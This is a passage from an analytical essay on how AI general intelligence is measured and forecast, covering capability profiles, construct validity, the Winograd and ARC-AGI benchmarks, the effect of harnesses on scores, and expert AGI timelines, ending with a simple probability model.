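Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by giving each system a profile across ten faculties instead of a single score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

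They propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty that vary in format and difficulty. Developers should not have access to the tasks, and an independent party should check the results. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The profile would then show, for each faculty, the percentage of these adults the system outperforms.

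This seems fairer than comparing a machine with an imaginary ideal adult, but it may be harsher than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. But most people are below the median on something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be. Chen and colleagues complain that critics ask more of machines than of any individual person, and this standard does the same.

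Burnell and colleagues measure only what a system can do, not how it does it, to avoid prescribing a particular design. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, have separate components for working memory and long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues drop the division between short-term and long-term memory because it describes how human brains work and might not apply to a machine. They measure only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

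They still have to decide what counts as the system. They recommend testing the model together with its harness, the software that manages its memory and tools, because people will use the two together. But a system that can search the internet doesn't need to remember historical events, so a history quiz would measure how well it searches. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show whether the ability comes from the model or the harness.

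So far, the framework is mainly a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how each faculty affects performance in real work.

### Tests made for people

Both frameworks take their lists of abilities from research on humans. This raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test that measures an ability in humans may not measure the same ability in machines.

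Repeating a list of digits is an example. People who can repeat longer lists tend to reason somewhat better, probably because both tasks draw on the same limited capacity. A psychologist can therefore learn a little about a person's reasoning from how many digits she can repeat. A cheap computer can repeat a million digits without being able to reason. The values of λ in the formula above come from differences between people, so they may not hold for a system that does the tasks in another way. Differences between people also can't reveal an ability that everybody has. If every adult can tell a cup from the table it stands on, a test of this ability won't correlate with anything, but a machine might still fail it.

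Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, apply this reasoning to claims that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. They conclude that the figures are effectively meaningless, because the models' results lack the pattern of correlations that lets the test measure general intelligence in people. They make a similar point about mindreading, where different tests agree fairly well for humans and other great apes. Evolution may explain this agreement, since apes have long had to cooperate and compete with each other. We have no comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for, so nobody knows which tests of them should agree.

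Researchers could start again by giving many tests to many models and seeing which scores correlate. But the largest models tend to be better at nearly everything, and most models learn from much the same text, so the correlations might reflect developers' budgets as much as the structure of machine intelligence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes related criticisms in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She points out that bar examiners assume a candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. This is so safe to assume about people that nobody states it, but it fails for a language model, so a pass may not predict the model's other abilities as it would a young lawyer's. One skill is often a good guide to similar skills in people but frequently isn't in AI systems, which is why she and others call the systems' intelligence "jagged".

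She gives several examples of scores that misled people. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, so that data probably included the earlier problems. A network that was good at recognising skin cancer had learned to associate it with rulers, because doctors often put one next to a lesion that worried them. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever their size. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

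These examples involve older systems, and models that reason before they answer are harder to mislead with small changes. But Mitchell's criticism of the method still applies to new models, because the percentage of correct answers alone does not show how a model got them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that a single distance separates an AI system from human intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any person's. If they are right, outperforming people in one area would not show that a system is close to human intelligence.

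### Measuring without a theory

Mitchell doesn't think researchers have to wait for a theory of the mind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she believes that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that psychologists who study babies and animals can help supply them. Babies and animals can't explain their answers either, so these psychologists have had to learn to design careful controls.

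One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans failed. He had been watching for the small, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number. Pfungst had no theory of how horses think, but like the psychologists who checked whether children were using a shortcut, he only needed a test that separated two explanations.

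Prediction may not need a theory either. Engineers already plan training runs from the regular fall in prediction error that Kaplan and colleagues measured. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the stronger claim, that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls, is unfalsifiable in its present form. Its supporters don't say in advance which abilities will appear or when, so an ability missing from one model might always appear in the next.

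Part of the unpredictability may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a completely correct answer goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Someone who counts only complete answers will think the ability arrived suddenly, though they could have predicted it by counting correct digits. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in the arithmetic of GPT models in 2023. So researchers can sometimes predict an ability better by measuring it more finely, even if they understand it no better, but they first have to know which ability to measure.

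Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also warn against concluding that machines lack intelligence just because nobody can measure it well. Things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer. Encouragingly, people built useful thermometers some two centuries before physicists had a good theory of heat. But early mercury and alcohol thermometers could agree at both ends of the scale and differ by several degrees in the middle, because the two liquids expand differently.

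The scores for AGI have the same flaw. The ordinary mean and the coherence measure both give 100% to a system with full marks on all ten components, but the mean gives GPT-5 57% or 58%, while the coherence measure gives it 24%. If a system did as well as people on every faculty, in hidden tests with good controls, most researchers would probably accept that it had general intelligence without first agreeing on an averaging rule, though some might suspect a shortcut that nobody had thought of. The recognition argument is therefore stronger as a claim that nobody can tell how far away AGI is than as a claim that nobody could tell when it had arrived. Measuring the distance means comparing systems that have some human abilities and lack others, and the scoring rules differ most on those systems.

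## What became of earlier claims about what machines lacked?

Critics of AI have often named an ability that machines lacked and proposed a test that they thought no machine could pass without it. Machines have since passed several of these tests. A pass may mean that the machine has the ability, that a machine can pass without it, or that developers prepared their systems for that test. How machines improved also matters for the building argument. If scaling existing methods was enough, the critics were wrong about what those methods could do. If the improvement took a new method, they were right that something was missing, even if nobody needed a theory of the mind to find it.

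### Common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same either way, so a reader apparently has to know something about putting things into containers. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. The test takes one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun is right about half the time. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one about a racing car going "fast".

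*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces what followed. In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than guessing. Kocijan's own system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% that November. Unlike the 2016 programs, these were transformers trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and the most successful were also trained on similar pronoun problems. Scaling also helped. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in 2019 without training on such problems, and GPT-3, a much larger model of nearly the same design, scored about 88% in 2020.

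Davis, who helped create the test, and Marcus, his co-author on the paper, now conclude that solving these sentences does not show common sense, let alone intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Later evidence partly supports him. In 2019 researchers released WinoGrande, a larger collection from which they had filtered out many sentences with giveaway associations. The best system scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. By 2023, however, GPT-4 scored about 88%. The original test was a poor proxy for common sense, but models have since acquired much of the ability it was meant to measure.

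### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that neural networks gave no reason to expect this. Ten years later, Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a larger test, called SCAN, in 2018. A network learns to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Its training examples include several verbs in many combinations, but "jump" only by itself, and it is then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The networks of the time scored nearly 100% on new commands that resembled the training examples but only about 1% on those with "jump". They also did badly on commands that needed longer sequences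 of actions than any in the training examples.

In 2022 a large OpenAI model scored 99.7% on the longer commands after Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed it a few examples of how to split a command into shorter ones. The same model scored only 16% when the examples worked through whole commands without splitting them. Scaling alone was therefore not enough, and people supplied the method for recombining the parts. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a small network on a long series of made-up languages in which words kept changing their meanings. It made almost no mistakes with "jump", but it still failed on the longer commands.

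The critics were right about the networks they tested, but wrong if they thought no neural network could learn to recombine parts. Networks learned to do this when they were trained differently. A network trained to copy only even numbers would probably still fail on odd ones today. Large models copy both because their training includes many kinds of copying.

### Marcus's lists

Marcus has also published many specific examples of AI failures. In August 2020 he and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, feels thirsty and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was now dead. Today's models handle this story easily, but their training data may include discussions of it, so new stories of the same kind are better evidence. Training methods have also changed. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, while today's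 models are also trained with reinforcement learning.

In 2022 Marcus argued in an essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and that scaling would not solve its core problems. Models improved a great deal in the next four years, so there was no general wall. But much of the improvement since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which he can fairly say was not the scaling he criticised. According to R&D World, he also predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users were disappointed with it in 2025. In a talk that October, he listed newer failures, such as systems that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. He has made the same general point since 1998, that neural networks often have problems with inputs unlike their training data.

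Marcus's December 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is a better test than a list of failures because it specifies what would prove him wrong. Marcus bet that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Success in one game doesn't show that a model can master almost any new game, but researchers have also tested models on unfamiliar games more systematically.

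### Chollet's definition and a sample puzzle

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with more training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks, his formula is roughly

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

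If two people with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a new card game, one after five rounds and the other after 500, the first has learned more efficiently.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. In one public example, 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

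```
Before            After
0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 0 0 0       0 0 3 0 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0       0 3 4 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 3 0       0 0 3 4 3 0
0 0 0 3 0 0       0 0 0 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The rule is that any space enclosed by green becomes yellow. The solver then has to apply it to a larger grid, where some green shapes have gaps and so must stay empty.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

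| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, two budgets | 75.7% and 87.5% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
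| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

The 2020 competition winner used no language model. It searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, and similar programs eventually reached about 50%. Four years of scaling raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 0% to 5%. OpenAI's later model o3 reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls o3's result a genuine breakthrough that more computing power could not have got from GPT-4. Using 172 times as much computing on each puzzle raised o3's score by about 12 points, at a cost of about $4,560 a puzzle, so scaling helped on this test once there was a method that could use it.

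ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as its predecessor but requires several steps of reasoning. People spend about five minutes on each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the earlier ones. ARC Prize had forecast that o3 might score below 30%, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%. But within sixteen months, the best models scored above 90%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical paper, a player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

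level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human standard on a level gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a machine that finished only the first three levels, each with twice the human number of actions, would score 10%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. People can solve all of the games, in the sense that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

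### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI had complained about this arrangement in July, when it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI found that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

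Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a harness built with knowledge of certain games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark from general settings available to every customer. He accepts the general settings, and the Provider Adapter uses only those.

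The 99.9% seems the better figure for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their own thoughts, but comparisons with older models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement in two months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so GPT-6.2's perfect score should not be compared with the 62.7% either.

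### Ability, weak test or preparation?

Astra's success is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, because the scored games were not public and ARC Prize had deliberately made them different from the public ones. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. Astra also kept precise notes on where objects were and how they interacted. In March, Mitchell said she did not think language models yet had the world models that people use to deal with novelty (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). Six months later, ARC Prize described Astra as building such models of its games.

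Developers may also have tailored their models to the tests. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's digit codes for colours in its reasoning, though nobody had told it the codes or named the test. ARC Prize believes that models have seen so many similar puzzles, perhaps millions of artificial ones, that they no longer need to adapt much to a new one. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public. It improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when one of those games combined rules in an unusual way.

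Even without such preparation, a test can be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Scores from October 2026 support this for ARC-AGI-1. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on that test and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. A correct grid also doesn't show how well the solver learned the rule, so *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver can reuse the rule on closely related problems.

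Chollet's definition counts all of a learner's experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game, so it leaves out the enormous amount of material a model has already trained on.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is much more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models caught up, which could look like changing the standard whenever AI meets it. But in December 2024 it gave a general criterion, saying that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Passing any single test can't meet that criterion. The criterion is still demanding, because a system could do nearly everything people do and fail on one odd kind of puzzle.

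The series gives mixed support to the building argument. Chollet was right that scaling the models of 2019 to 2024 would not be enough. In the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". *ARC-AGI-3* adds that even the latest models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without extended reasoning. A new method changed the scores, and developers found it without first explaining how people solve these puzzles. The cause of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 is less clear, since Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain and OpenAI has changed several things at once between models.

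### Predictions that machines would soon match people

People who expected human-level AI have a poor record too.

| Prediction | Date it implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs | 1968 | Has not happened |
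| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good, 1965: a machine far more intelligent than any person will probably exist | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk, 2020: AI will be vastly smarter than people in under five years | 2025 | Did not happen |
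| Musk, 2024: AI will be smarter than the smartest person, probably within two years | April 2026 | Not by any agreed measure |

Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and they expected the same approach to extend to most other thinking. They had a theory of how people solve problems, so their overconfidence did not come from ignoring the mind. They drew too broad a conclusion from a narrow success, and some of their critics made a similar mistake when they took one failure of one kind of program as evidence about machines in general.

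### Claims that still stand

Some of these claims still hold as of late November 2026. Models do not keep learning from everyday use as people do, and they remain weak at judging open-ended research. They also state falsehoods with confidence. TNW reports that on a knowledge test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, when GPT-6 Astra could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of saying so. The previous model's rate was 92%, so this is a big improvement, but GPT-6 Astra is still far from reliable.

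Reliability on long computer tasks is a weakness too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models have to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would have about a 91% chance of success on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. It would then complete a job that needed ten such answers without error only about 39% of the time.

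In practice, the model probably gets some questions right every time and others almost never, which would make its failures easier to predict. Human analysts make mistakes too, so the figure alone doesn't show how far the model falls short of them. But the model that solved every ARC-AGI-3 game still doesn't reliably find the right number in a spreadsheet.

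## How should gaps in the theory affect AGI forecasts?

A forecaster has to judge whether better versions of today's systems will fix failures such as GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes with spreadsheets, or whether fixing them will take an idea nobody has had yet. According to the forecasting argument, she can't tell without a theory of the mind, so forecasts of early AGI are unfounded. Gaps in the theory do make precise dates untrustworthy, but this is as true of late dates as of early ones.

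### How forecasters treat a missing idea

The simplest forecasts extend a trend. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND Corporation's review of the field, the length at which systems succeed half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the doubling time, d, stays the same, then

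wait = d × log₂(target length / present length)

If systems can now do one-hour tasks and AGI requires doing tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, task length must double about 11 times. That would take 6.4 years at seven months per doubling, or 3.7 years at four months.

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a necessary idea is missing. If year-long tasks require continual learning and current methods can't supply it, progress will slow at a task length that can't be inferred from past data. Someone who trusts the trend can reasonably reply that new ideas, such as training models to reason, helped produce it, so extending it assumes only that new ideas will keep coming, though the next one may be harder to find than the last.

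Other forecasters extrapolate computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model compared the computing power developers could afford with estimates of what a brain uses, and gave a median date of about 2050. Later versions with faster trends give about 2030. The model assumes that enough computing power leads to AGI, as the RAND review points out, and therefore that someone will know how to use that power to build it.

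Experts who forecast AGI in surveys have to make their own allowance for the chance that a necessary idea is missing. Suppose one researcher is nearly sure that current methods will produce AGI in about ten years. Her colleague thinks there is an even chance that current methods will produce it within ten years, and that otherwise AGI will take a century. Both have a median of about 2036, so their answers would look the same in a survey that collected only medians.

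A few forecasters estimate the probability that AGI depends on a missing idea. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) put a 70% chance on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware producing AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the possibility that language models, and anything roughly like them, will fail. In that case he expected AGI to take much longer, but he did not estimate how long.

The RAND review links AGI forecasts to views about what current designs lack. People who think current designs need only scaling and small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs specific new designs expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. So people who believe an idea is missing typically add ten to thirty years. These delays are guesses,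 because nobody has data on how long such an idea takes to find.

### Have trends been a good guide?

Predictions of human-level AI have mostly failed, but forecasters have done better over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts, which extrapolated existing trends, were also too low.

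This is evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast AI without a theory, though only over short periods.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that the trends measure the right thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research. He says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the well-known forecasts implied. He had little data from Anthropic, which has published less. If he is right, the formula above overstates the present task length and understates the doubling time.

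### Current forecasts

Forecasts from the past few years differ by more than two decades, partly because they concern different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several definitions and finds that one prominent forecast, the prediction of "AGI 2027" in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* (October 2026), doesn't define AGI. The forecasts below are more definite. The AI Impacts survey is reported in the RAND review, the blogger Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the AI Futures Project's in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his in an interview described in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

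| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
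| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | mid-2028 |

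Apart from Hassabis's estimate, all the dates are medians. Kokotajlo's milestone, which his group calls the automated coder, requires much less than AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most of its panel members agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median forecast for that is 80%, so it gives AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

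Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Yet the median forecast for automating every job was 2116, 69 years later than the median for such a machine. The RAND review attributes this gap partly to the time it takes to put AI to use, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Researchers apparently imagined different things when they answered the two questions.

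The review also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found that experts' forecasts resembled those of non-experts and tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The 2047 and 2050 dates were both 24 years away when experts gave them. This may be chance, especially as the 2022 version of the AI Impacts survey gave 2060, but it is a reason not to treat these dates as measurements.

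Even a single group's forecasts can change a lot within months. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AI became superhuman in 2027. In December its new model gave May 2031 as a typical date for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his personal median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the project thought AI would more likely than not be able to automate all AI research in 2027, a view that the blogger thezvi considers slightly too confident in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

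Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for the April change. New METR data led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this target to one year. In the simple formula, starting from one hour, these two changes shorten the wait from 5.8 years to 3.7. The project's own forecasting model is more complicated, but it also needs a target. Kokotajlo had to rely on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 to choose his. A theory of what people do in a three-year project, and which parts of it can't be broken into shorter tasks, would help to set the target.

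### Do researchers think an idea is missing?

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. The Decoder reports that the association's panel of 24 researchers found weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with the expectations of company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

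The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before much of the progress that came from training models to reason. The survey question was also about scaling, not timing, so a respondent could consistently think that scaling won't be enough and that somebody will find the missing idea next year.

A smaller survey shows that some researchers hold views like this. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Since that total and the 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least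 18% must have said both that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The sample is too small to represent the field. For superintelligence, 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

Hassabis also combines the two views. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which Fortune (2026) reported alongside Yann LeCun's stronger claim that language models will never get there. In April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Yet in October he shortened his estimate to two to three years, from the five to ten he had given the previous December. His standard is also demanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing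 whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He evidently expects researchers to find the missing ideas quickly.

### A worked example

A simple model can separate the question of whether an idea is missing from the question of how long it would take to find. Let s be the probability that current methods, with ordinary improvements, are sufficient for AGI, and let t be the probability that they then deliver it by the end of 2030. If they aren't sufficient, suppose that researchers find the missing idea at an average rate of r per year and have y usable years in which to find it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then

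P = s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−r × y))

For illustration, let s be 0.5, t be 0.6 and r be 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. About four years remain until the end of 2030, so if turning the idea into a working system takes one year, y is 3. The first part of the formula is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. In the second part, the chance of finding the idea in time is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 0.26, and half of that is 0.13. The total is about 43%.

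| Assumption changed | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Current methods have only a 20% chance of being sufficient | 33% |
| Ideas arrive at 0.3 a year | 60% |
| Two separate ideas are missing, each arriving at 0.1 a year | 33% |
| Current methods certainly fail | 26% |
| Current methods certainly fail, and ideas arrive at 0.02 a year | 6% |

Even if current methods are certain to fail, an average wait of ten years for the missing idea still leaves the chance at about one in four. To justify saying that AGI can't be near, someone also has to believe that the idea will come slowly, as Paul Allen did when he wrote about a "complexity brake".

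History doesn't settle the rate. Patel's essay is written mostly as a debate, and its sceptic points out that the step from LSTMs to transformers took more than twenty years, which suggests a rate of about 0.05 ideas a year. But only seven years separate the transformer from the first models trained to reason at length, which suggests about 0.14. These figures depend on which events count as ideas of the right size, and nobody knows how big the missing idea is.

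New evidence should change s. According to the RAND review, the most informative evidence will be how well the next, much more expensive models do on unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long problems with many steps. If such a model does well, and that result was twice as likely if current methods are sufficient as if they aren't, then s rises from one half to two thirds and the total from 43% to 49%.

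The model treats current methods as either sufficient or insufficient, although they might produce most of an AGI and need other methods for the rest. In the model, an idea is equally likely to arrive in any year, however many people are looking for it and however much computing power they have. The model leaves out wars, chip shortages and any decision by governments or companies to slow down. It also requires people to agree on what AGI is and to recognise the missing idea when they see it, although a new method may look unimpressive until somebody has spent years improving it.

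### Why ignorance works in both directions

The worked example assumed an exact rate, but nobody knows the real rate. Suppose the idea is equally likely to be easy, with a rate of 0.3 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.02 a year.

| Wait for the missing idea | Rate known to be 0.1 | Rate equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 10% | 14% |
| Under three years | 26% | 33% |
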